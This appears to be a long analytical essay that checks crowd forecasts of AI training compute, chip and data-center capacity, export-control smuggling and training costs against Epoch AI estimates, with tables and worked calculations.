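The February 2023 result depends on the rule that training had to end by the deadline. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's president shared a post dating the end of GPT-4's training to August 8, 2022. Most of the article is rumor about newer models, so it is a weak source, but the exact day hardly matters. Training only had to end a few weeks before the March 2023 release to meet the deadline.

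Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 243,000 petaFLOP/s-days

This is 4.2 times the crowd's median forecast and twice its 75th percentile. The median was 81% too high, but it would have been 76% too low if Metaculus had counted GPT-4.

On a bell curve fitted to the forecast's quartiles on a logarithmic scale, the actual result was at about the 30th percentile and GPT-4 would have been at about the 91st. The forecast gave GPT-4's value roughly half the density it gave the actual result, so the log score would have dropped from 0.87 to about −0.2, slightly worse than a flat forecast.

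The question's title refers to the maximum compute "ever used in training an AI experiment", which taken literally includes a finished model that the developer hasn't announced. However, the organizers of the 2019 trend questions had told forecasters that an experiment was dated by its first public announcement, and an early subdomain question was about "a published AI system". The result of 31,713 is consistent with counting only announced models, but it could also mean that the resolver had no figure for GPT-4.

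A rule based on announcements is practical. One workshop participant noted that most experiments become public only one to three years later, and a question that waited for all of them might stay open for years. But the rule makes the answer depend on release schedules. Measured up to February 2023, the growth rate is 2.2× a year; measured from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it is about 4.5×, in line with Epoch's trend. The crowd's forecast of 2.5× to 2.8× was therefore too high for the question as Metaculus resolved it, but too low for the underlying growth in training runs.

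### The later dates in the group

The date that Metaculus resolved at about 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is hard to identify. It must be after February 2023, when the record was still 31,713. It is very probably before February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took about 5.3 million petaFLOP/s-days to train. If the resolver also accepted Epoch's current estimate of 579,000 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, the date falls within 2023.

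The model is also hard to identify. The closest matches in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 289,000 and xAI's Grok-2 at 347,000, but neither would have held the record because the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra was already public when they came out. The most likely candidate is GPT-4, which would mean the figure came from an estimate about a third higher than Epoch's, but nothing confirms this.

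The forecast for that date is uncertain too. Metaculus has displayed the 321,000 result beside the community's figures for January 2022, a median of 16,980 and an upper quartile of 37,330. Its display of the 13,542 result shows that the figures belong to that date. If they were the forecast for the 321,000 result, the forecast would be a huge miss. The positive baseline score beside them confirms the mix-up, because a forecast could hardly earn one if the result were almost nine times its upper quartile.

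For another, still unresolved date, the community's median was 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days (6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP), with quartiles of 7.02 million and 1.1 billion (6.1 × 10²⁶ and 9.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP). The median is 13.5 times Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. If the date is the end of 2030, the last in the group, the median implies growth of only about 1.6× a year after Grok-3. If it is the end of 2026, the implied rate is 4× a year. The median is of little use without its date, since it could mean that forecasters expected scaling to slow sharply or to continue.

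### The record in late 2026

Metaculus's newer group question asks for the highest estimated training compute in FLOP by various years. At some point after March 14, 2025, Metaculus displayed a value of 5 × 10²⁶ without showing which year it was for. Epoch gives the same estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and only a slightly lower one for Grok 3, released that February. The crowd was therefore either restating an existing record or expecting little or no growth by the forecast year.

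The published record stayed at Grok 4's level for about a year, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in 2026. A higher figure appeared in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times count of 18 quintillion operations for OpenAI's first GPT model and nearly an octillion for GPT-6 Astra, about 50 million times as many. Multiplying 18 quintillion by 50 million gives about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10 million petaFLOP/s-days.

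If that is right, the record only doubled between February 2025 and October 2026. Had it grown 5× a year from Grok-3, it would have reached almost 7 × 10²⁷, more than seven times as high. Since GPT-4, the record has grown about 2.9× a year.

Epoch AI still reports growth of 5× a year, and the two figures are compatible. Epoch fits its trend to models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out. Grok-3 was about seven times as large as GPT-4.5, the next largest model with an estimate from outside xAI and Anthropic, so it set a record far above other developers' models, and those developers then caught up. A forecaster who applies 5× a year to the latest record after a jump like that will tend to overshoot. The published record may also be too low, because Epoch has no compute estimate for several leading models.

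The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question has a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at almost that much, so an ordinary estimation error could determine whether it counts.

A shortage of hardware doesn't explain the slow growth of the record. Lee (2025) calculated the largest site's monthly capacity in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Twenty such runs total 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that data center could have trained Grok 4 in about five weeks. Developers also use their chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. The workshop participants had listed this scenario in 2019, in which total compute keeps growing but developers spread it over many experiments, so the largest one grows more slowly.

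### How long a run can last

Developers can also make a run larger by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, because runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The reason is that a long run has to start early, with older chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts $T$ years, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $r$ per year. What the run achieves is then proportional to

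$$T \times e^{-rT}$$

The first factor increases with a longer run, and the second decreases with an earlier start. The product is largest when $T = 1/r$. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year, so $r = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.40$ and $T \approx 0.71$ years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

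If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×. Epoch points out that developers could compensate by training on more chips, either by building faster or by linking several sites. The limit on training time is therefore a reason to lower long-range forecasts somewhat, but it doesn't cap them.

Run length and cluster size together give a rough maximum for a single site. The largest known data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, 40% utilization and nine months of training, or 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

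1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 16 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which would raise the maximum to about 3.5 × 10²⁸.

### The long-range forecasts

Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many* has the longest horizon of these questions and no fixed date. Forecasters have to predict both when economic growth will pass that threshold and how much compute developers will be using by then. An earlier reading, from seven forecasters, had a median of 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a range from 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 9.3 × 10³¹. By 2026 there were eight forecasters, the median had risen 15-fold to 5.5 × 10³⁰, and the top of the range had risen about ten-million-fold to 1.1 × 10³⁹. With so few forecasters, one new or revised forecast can change the results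 that much.

The lower end of the 2026 range, 4.1 × 10²⁸, is only slightly more than Hyperion could do in nine months. The median is about 6,000 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. The record would reach the median in early 2032 if it grew 5× a year, and in the second half of 2033 if it grew 3.6× a year. The upper end would require almost 80 billion data centers like Colossus 2, each running for nine months. It makes sense only for a forecaster who expects explosive growth to come very late, after computing technology has changed radically.

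Some forecasts on the smaller questions are hard to reconcile with any realistic path for training compute. The two forecasters on one question gave a 77.5% chance that a model trained with more than "10e28" FLOP would be exfiltrated (copied outside its developer's control) before 2028. Read literally, 10e28 is 10²⁹. Such a model would have to be trained first, which would take Colossus 2 more than five years. If the question writer meant 10²⁸, training would take a little over six months. That is possible, but the record for training compute would still have to grow elevenfold in not much more than a year.

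Another question is how much more training compute the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian one, as of January 1, 2030. At one point the median forecast was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from 24 forecasters, with a range up to 2.7 × 10²⁶. In Epoch's mid-2025 list, the gap between Grok-3 and GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese model with an estimate, was already about 4.2 × 10²⁶. In 2026, with 28 forecasters, the median was still only 3.6 × 10²⁵. The gap could still close by 2030, but more likely most of the forecasters entered their numbers before Grok-3 came out and never updated them.

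## Forecasts of chips, supercomputers and computing capacity

The supply of hardware limits how many large training runs developers can carry out. The Forecasting AI Progress tournament used the TOP500 list of supercomputers and the performance per dollar of graphics cards as proxies for that supply. Since 2023, Metaculus has asked about AI chips directly.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. Tournament forecasters predicted their combined speed, the speed of the fastest one and the United States' share of the total. The table shows the Metaculus prediction for each question. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

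| Question | List | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined speed (exaFLOPS) | June 2021 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.99 | 2.80 |
| Combined speed (exaFLOPS) | November 2021 | 3.47 | 3.95 | 4.47 | 3.04 |
| Combined speed (exaFLOPS) | November 2022 | 4.72 | 5.42 | 6.17 | 4.86 |
| Fastest machine (exaFLOPS) | November 2022 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| US share (%) | June 2021 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 36.3 | 30.6 |
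| US share (%) | November 2022 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 43.7 |

Four of the six results fell inside the middle half of the forecast. All four speed forecasts were too high, by 11% to 30%.

A single machine can change these numbers a lot. Frontier, an American government supercomputer that topped the list in November 2022, supplied 1.10 of the 4.86 exaFLOPS. Without it, the US share would have been about 27% instead of 43.7%.

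The TOP500 list is a poor guide to AI training capacity. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas developers train AI models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Owners also have to submit their machines voluntarily, and most AI companies don't. The list also omits New Generation Sunway, the machine used for BaGuaLu.

Chip sales show how much the TOP500 leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, its main AI chip before the H100, in 2022. At the A100's 64-bit peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second, those chips could do almost 14 exaFLOPS, nearly three times the whole list's measured speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, they could do about 220 exaFLOPS. Metaculus' *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer on* (2022) nonetheless remains open until 2123.

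### Graphics cards

Among the tournament's compute questions, forecasters did worst on graphics card performance per dollar, measured as a card's G3D Mark (a score from a set of 3D graphics tests) divided by its price. For January 2022, the median from 45 forecasters was 68.8, with an interquartile range of 63.7 to 73.8, but the actual value was 23.2.

A threefold price rise is enough to explain the whole miss, and cards hadn't become slower. A card with a score of 20,000 gives 68.8 points per dollar at $291 and 23.2 at $862. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and cryptocurrency miners were buying the same cards as gamers. Miners will pay more for a card when the coins it can produce are worth more, so rising coin prices also made graphics cards more expensive.

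The forecast for June 2021 had already missed, with a median of 62.9 against a result of 40.8. The error was smaller than for January 2022, but the log score was worse (−8.07 against −5.67) because the forecast was very narrow. Its middle half ran from 60.9 to 65.9, and it put less than 1/250 as much density on the result as a flat forecast would have. Forecasters made it about four months ahead, when the card shortage was already under way, and may have expected prices to return to normal quickly.

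Developers train large models on data-center chips that they buy or rent under contracts, not on retail cards, so the price spike is weak evidence of what AI training cost at the time. It does show that a metric that includes price can fall by two-thirds while the technology improves.

### The largest training cluster

On August 16, 2023, Metaculus opened a group question on the number of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI) in the largest cluster used to train an AI model by the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, Metaculus listed a mix of results and forecasts for it beside Barnett's question on 100 trillion parameters: 50,940 GPUs for 2023, 200,000 for 2024 and more than 300,000 for 2025.

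The value for 2023 is a result, because Metaculus elsewhere gives 50,900 as the final answer for one of the dates. The value for 2025 must be a forecast, since that year hadn't ended. The 200,000 is probably also a result. Medians of continuous forecasts are rarely so round, and the number matches xAI's Colossus 1 cluster, which State of AI's *Compute Index* lists with 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

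Metaculus showed a result of 50,900 and a median forecast of 27,900 from seven forecasters, with quartiles of 23,650 and 33,550. If this was their forecast for 2023, they expected a cluster slightly larger than GPT-4's, and the actual cluster was almost twice as large as they expected. The result probably refers to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December. The crowd's baseline score was still positive, at 18.2. A result so far above the upper quartile would normally score worse than a flat forecast, so the crowd's distribution was probably wider or higher for much of the time the question was open.

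Chip counts are also hard to compare when the chips are of different types. Epoch AI records how many chips developers used for several large models. The last column below gives these counts in H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's conversion rates and the chip types usually reported for each model.

| Model | Number of chips | Type | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 | A100 | 7,900 |
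| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 57,000 | Google TPU v4 | 7,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | H100 | 16,384 |
| Grok 3 | 80,000 | H100 | 80,000 |
| Grok 4 | 200,000 | H100 and H200 | 200,000 |

Llama 3.1's cluster had the fewest chips in the table but twice the computing capacity of GPT-4's or Gemini's. The conversion to H100 equivalents depends on the number format. Epoch compares 8-bit speeds, and the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while the TPU v4 runs no faster. At 16-bit speeds, Gemini's cluster would be equivalent to about 15,900 H100s, roughly the same as Llama's.

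The 2023 result doesn't match Epoch's raw count for Gemini. The resolver may have used a different estimate of the number of TPUs or converted them to A100 equivalents. At 16-bit peak speeds, 57,000 TPUs are equivalent to about 50,200 A100s, which is within 2% of the official answer. That could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the three listed values as plain chip counts.

The upper bound of 300,000 was 12 times the size of GPT-4's cluster, which must have looked generous in 2023. By November 2025 the crowd's median for that year was above the bound, so the forecast no longer gave a specific size, only "more than 300,000". Even if that turned out to be correct, it would be very weak evidence of how well forecasters understood the buildout.

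The real figure may have been well above the bound. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. The campus would count only if Anthropic had used enough of it to train one model. The choice of unit also matters near the bound. Colossus 1's 200,000 H100s and H200s fall below it, but Epoch estimates that the whole site, presumably including newer chips, has around 300,000 H100-equivalents.

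### How Epoch counts the world's chips

No chip maker publishes a full list of what it has sold, so Epoch AI infers sales from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Broadly, it works out how much a company earned from each type of chip and divides by the price to get the number of units. It then multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

Epoch estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s, the successor to the H100, in the first quarter of 2025 at roughly $37,000 each, for a total of $19.3 billion. A B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the quarter's sales added 1.3 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 1.5 million.

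The quality of the evidence varies by company. For Google's TPUs, Epoch relies on the accounts of Broadcom, which helps to make them. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its error ranges for that company too literally. It calls its figures for Amazon's older chips speculative. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, so its figures matter most.

Epoch then fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. The slope corresponds to growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), or a doubling about every seven months.

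Chips that a company has sold aren't necessarily running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A question about "available" capacity could therefore have answers that differ by 40% even if they use the same sales figure.

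### Total capacity in 2028

In October 2025 a Metaculus question on total capacity in 2028 had a median of 64.8 million H100-equivalents. Only three people had forecast, so the median is hardly a crowd forecast. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projected much higher capacity, growing from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

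Dean built that forecast from two rates. Chips would become 1.35× as efficient each year, in line with Epoch's historical trend, and factories would produce 1.65× as much chip area. Dean based the second rate on expected bottlenecks in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and in fast memory chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of capacity for making the silicon itself, because AI chips used at most 3% of its two most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Multiplied together, the two rates give growth of about 2.2× a year.

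Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch's figure of 20 million. The match is partly luck, because Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and the two errors nearly canceled. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to roughly double during 2025. Epoch found that it tripled, which puts it at a little under 7 million at the end of 2024.

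Dean's definition is also slightly stricter because it excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's speed. Epoch's count includes several such products, mainly Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's older chips, but they make up only about 0.9 million of the 20 million.

Starting from Epoch's 20 million, the total at the end of 2027 depends on what one assumes about sales:

| Basis | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2027 |
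|---|---|
| Sales stay at their level in the third quarter of 2025 | 51 |
| Metaculus median, three forecasters | 64.8 |
| Dean's forecast | 100 |
| Spending grows 70% a year and chips get 30% more cost-effective | 114 |
| Epoch's trend of 3.3× a year | 218 (146 to 336) |

The 3.3× trend gives more than three times the Metaculus median, and even the bottom of the trend's range is more than twice that median. Counting only operating chips, with a one-quarter delay, still gives about 174 million.

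The trend is probably too steep to last until then. To reach 218 million, chip makers would have to sell about 150 million H100-equivalents in 2027 alone, more than 11 times as many as in 2025. At Dean's projected cost of $15,000 each, these would cost over $2 trillion. The estimate of 114 million is more believable. It multiplies recent growth in the large cloud companies' spending (about 70% a year, according to Epoch) by the usual improvement in computing capacity per dollar. Capacity sold each year would then grow by about 2.2×, nearly the same as Dean's rate, although Dean's is based on factories rather than budgets.

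The Metaculus median looks too low under every one of these assumptions except a halt in growth. Chip makers sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If sales had stayed at that rate, the total would reach 51 million. If 2026 goes as the spending figures suggest, the total will be about 49 million by the end of that year, and sales would have to fall by almost half in 2027 for the total to match the median of 64.8 million. Sales could fall that much if investors lost confidence, but that is an odd central forecast. There were only three forecasters, and most likely none of them had looked up the current stock and extrapolated from it.

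### Ownership, cloud capacity and power

*What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity held by a* (2025) drew far more forecasters. The 85 participants predict that the organization with the most compute will hold 25.4% of overall capacity on January 1, 2028. This implies essentially no change from the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, or about 5 million H100-equivalents.

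Dean expected ownership to even out by the end of 2027, with Google falling from 21% to 18% and Microsoft and Amazon each rising to 18%. If Dean is right, the crowd's forecast is about seven points too high. But Google's lead has not been shrinking as Dean expected, at least by Epoch's count, so the crowd's forecast seems safer.

How the resolver interprets "held" could matter more than either forecast. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but cloud companies owned virtually all of them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents much of it to customers, including Anthropic. Google's share would therefore be much lower if the resolver counted compute by who uses it instead of who owns it.

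Cloud companies rarely say how many chips they have, but outsiders can estimate a customer's rented computing capacity from the power capacity of its data centers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembled Nvidia's sales a few months earlier. It divides the added power among the chip types, using the power each chip draws in a server plus about 14% for other equipment. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

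Epoch checked this estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, converted at the going hourly price of chips. That method gave 1.64 million, close enough to support the first estimate. The two methods differed more for 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

Power is a worse guide to growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has newer chips, draws roughly 630. In Dean's forecast, the world's AI chips grow 5.6-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, but their power needs grow only fourfold, from 15 to 62 gigawatts. At the same average power per chip, the Metaculus median would need about 40 gigawatts.

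Individual data centers are still small compared with those totals. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and Colossus 2 set a record of 946 megawatts in June 2026. In Epoch's timeline, Colossus 2 reaches 1,531 megawatts in February 2027, and Meta's Hyperion site takes the record with 1,676 megawatts at the start of 2028.

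Good Judgment Open's data center question is about announced plans, which can differ widely from capacity in use. The leader when the question opened was Microsoft's Wisconsin site, which was planned to reach three and a half times the power of the 2026 record-holder by 2027. That plan has apparently been delayed or scaled back, since Epoch expects Hyperion to take the record in 2028 with half the power planned for the Wisconsin site. A question that counts announcements might not reflect this change.

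### Chinese orders and smuggling

American export controls restrict which AI chips companies can sell to China, so Chinese supply depends partly on policy. Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips that supported research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the thresholds are low compared with the market.

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of U.S. or U.S.-allied* (2024) had a deadline of the end of 2026. The forecast was 31% in October 2024, the final forecast was 50%, and the question resolved Yes. The crowd's baseline score was −11.3.

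The 31% is puzzling because Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the export controls, and the chip was popular in China. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 640,000 of them in the first three quarters of 2024. Either the criteria excluded weak chips, or forecasters doubted that a credible report would attribute a large order to a particular firm. Such reports soon appeared. Liu's article in The Information, *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion in*, reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s within three months.

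At about $12,000 each, $16 billion buys 1.3 million chips. But an H20 is only 15% as fast as an H100, so the order comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Forecasters were more confident about Chinese-made chips. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* stood at 95% in October 2024, with 38 forecasters. By June 2026 the question was still unresolved and stood at 90%, with 70 forecasters. A copy with the same title on a play-money market gives the threshold for a large order as more than 20,000 chips that are both designed and fabricated in China.

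Supply alone can't explain the wait, since Epoch estimates that Huawei sold about 200,000 Ascend chips in every quarter of 2025, ten times the threshold. But the question requires a credible report of one firm's order, and chips with foreign-made silicon don't count. Huawei's sales over 2024 and 2025 totaled about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world total, so even a Yes resolution wouldn't show whether China had a large domestic supply.

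Metaculus' *Will controlled AI chips be smuggled into China through any of the* (2024), which covers 12 countries as possible routes before 2026, has the same limitation. In July 2025 the forecasts were highest for Singapore (86%) and Taiwan (72%) and lowest for Sri Lanka (10%). Together they imply that the crowd expected smuggling through about six of the 12. Most had barely moved since December 2024, although the forecast Metaculus displayed for Vietnam had dropped from 85% to 70%.

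None of these probabilities measures the volume of smuggling. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. At $37,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 B200s, or 68,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so it probably bought fewer. Smuggling on this scale is serious for export enforcement, but 68,000 H100-equivalents is only about 0.3% of world capacity.

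*How much of Nvidia's quarterly 2024 revenue (FY 2025) will come from* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) comes closer to measuring supply, because it asked 16 Metaculus forecasters to predict Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China. Revenue still overstates the computing power that China received. At Epoch's prices, an H100-equivalent cost about $80,000 in the form of H20s, $25,000 as an H100 and under $15,000 as a B200. A dollar therefore bought a Chinese company less than a fifth as much computing capacity in H20s as it bought an American company in B200s.

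## Forecasts of training costs and AI investment

A training run has no single price, because developers keep using their chips after the run ends and rarely disclose what they paid to buy or rent them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's main study of the subject, estimates GPT-4's cost at $40 million by one method and the purchase price of its hardware at $800 million. Forecasters therefore need to know which kind of cost a question refers to.

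### Pricing GPT-4

The simplest method is to suppose that the developer rented every chip at a cloud company's public price:

$$\text{cost} = \text{price per chip-hour} \times \text{chip-hours}$$

If OpenAI's A100s ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP took about 56 million chip-hours, equivalent to 25,000 chips running for three months. Stanford's annual AI Index estimated the cost of training GPT-4 at $79 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. The data-graphics site Voronoi reports that the Index calculated such costs from cloud rental prices. At 56 million chip-hours, $79 million works out to a rental price of about $1.40 per chip-hour.

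Public rental prices probably overstate what a large developer pays, since most own their hardware or have private deals. Cottier and colleagues prefer to count the value that the hardware loses during the run, which is its amortized cost, and add the electricity. They assume that a chip loses value because newer chips do more work per dollar. That improvement runs at $r = 0.14$ powers of ten per year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its original price after one year. The cost of the hardware is then

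$$\text{amortized cost} \approx V \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times r \ln 10$$

where $V$ is the value of one chip at the start of training, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

For GPT-4, $800 million spread over 25,000 chips is $32,000 each. OpenAI started training about two years after the A100 came out, by which time each chip was worth about $16,800. The formula gives

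16,800 × (56,000,000 ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $35 million

Electricity adds a few million dollars, bringing the total close to the published $40 million. The rental price is about twice that, and Cottier and colleagues found the same average ratio across the models they studied.

Neither method covers the work that leads up to the final run. To include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4. For GPT-4, this raised the amortized cost of the hardware to $90 million. They then added pay for research staff, including company shares. For the 284 listed contributors, they had to guess the share of working time spent on the model, using a median of 20% and a plausible range of 5% to 80%.

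Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of four models, of which staff made up 29% to 49% and hardware 47% to 64%. Applying the hardware shares to GPT-4's $90 million gives a full cost of roughly $140 million to $190 million.

*Report on frontier model training* bases its half-billion-dollar figure on company finances. Part of the evidence is a leak that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. OpenAI also used its computers for other work that year, so the leaked figure is better read as a ceiling on GPT-4's share of the 2022 budget than as the cost of one training run.

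| What the estimate counts | GPT-4, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus electricity | 40 |
| Cloud rental for the final run | 79 |
| Hardware value lost over the whole development | 90 |
| The same, plus electricity and staff | about 140–190 |
| Estimate from company finances | 500 |
| Buying the hardware | 800 |

The method can also change which model was the most expensive. GPT-4 cost more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra by amortized cost ($40 million versus $30 million), but far less at rental prices ($79 million versus $192 million). Google makes its own chips, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what the chips cost Google to produce, whereas a rental price is what Google charges outsiders.

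Very low training cost figures usually cover only a small part of the total spending. Visual Capitalist mentions s1, a model from Stanford and the University of Washington that cost $6 to train. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model, and the $6 excludes everything its original developer spent.

Growth rates are much less sensitive to the method. Since 2016, costs for the ten most compute-intensive models at any time have grown by 2.4× a year on the amortized measure and by 2.5× both at rental prices and for buying the hardware. The choice of models matters more. Excluding models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are uncertain, raises the amortized rate to about 3× a year. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, estimated growth of about 3.1× a year for systems from 2009 to 2022. It used its results to forecast when a single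 run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would reach that cost in late 2030 if costs grew by 3.1× a year and in early 2033 if they grew by 2.4×.

### The most expensive run, year by year

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened on June 19, 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, and stays open until the end of 2030. It is a group question with answers in millions of dollars. It has 25 forecasters, and Metaculus counts 17 of them for the first year.

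That first year is almost certainly 2023, because Metaculus was already showing its result in December 2024, before the 2024 record could be final. The result was $178 million. The community's median forecast of $127.7 million was 28% too low, but the result fell between the quartiles of $60.3 million and $213.7 million. The baseline score was 18.0, equivalent to giving the result about 1.4 times the density that a flat forecast would. The peer score of 65.4 was much better than for the January 2022 compute question, which suggests that individual forecasters disagreed widely and that the median did well by combining their forecasts.

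The best guess is that the $178 million is a cloud rental cost. The closest published number for a single run is the $192 million rental estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the resolver may have used a different version of that estimate. The full cost of developing GPT-4 would also fit, but people don't normally count staff pay and early experiments as part of a training run. The figure can't be a purchase price, and it can't be an amortized cost because Epoch's highest amortized figure for that period was $40 million.

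The forecast scored well partly because the crowd guessed correctly how costs would be counted. Under a different definition, the answer could have been $40 million, which was below the crowd's lower quartile, or $800 million, which was almost four times the upper quartile. The same forecast would then have scored much worse.

The forecasts for later years are harder to use, because Metaculus displayed them without saying which year each was for:

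| Row, in order | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year (resolved at 178) | 60 | 128 | 214 |
| Next row | 222 | 379 | 566 |
| Next row | 625 | 873 | at the $1 billion bound |
| Last row | 919 | at the bound | at the bound |

If the rows are consecutive years, the medians grow by 2.1× from the first result and then by 2.3×, which is very close to the historical rate of 2.4×. The rows can therefore reasonably be read as 2024, 2025 and 2026, though a group question can skip years. In July 2025 Metaculus listed a single value of $734 million for the question, again without a year.

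The last row's median is now at the $1 billion upper bound, so it gives no specific figure, as with the 2025 forecast for the largest cluster. The bound left plenty of room in 2023, when it was 25 times GPT-4's amortized cost and 13 times its rental cost. It was only 1.25 times the purchase price of the hardware, another sign that the question writer didn't have purchase prices in mind.

Whether training costs have reached $1 billion depends on how they are estimated. Cottier and colleagues projected that the amortized cost of the most expensive announced model would reach $1 billion at the start of 2027. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. A running record that the writer Dror Poleg keeps from Epoch's data shows a much slower rise, roughly tenfold between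 GPT-4 and July 2026. That puts the record cost at about $400 million amortized, or very roughly $800 million at rental prices.

A tenfold rise in a little over three years is only about 2× a year. Epoch's general trend of 3.5× a year would have produced a more than sixtyfold rise in that time. Missing data probably explains some of the difference, because Epoch has cost estimates for only some models. If the last row is for 2026, the crowd's forecast of $1 billion or more may well be right, but the published estimates can't yet confirm it.

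### Share prices as a stand-in for investment

The Forecasting AI Progress tournament had no question on what companies spent on AI. Its economic questions used figures that were easy to look up and seemed likely to rise if AI did well. The table shows the Metaculus prediction for six of these questions. IGM is a fund of North American technology stocks.

| Question | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result |
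|---|---|---|---|---|
| US semiconductor production index, April 2021 | 198.0 | 199.8 | 201.9 | 198.8 |
| Price of IGM, June 2021 ($) | 364 | 387 | 411 | 393 |
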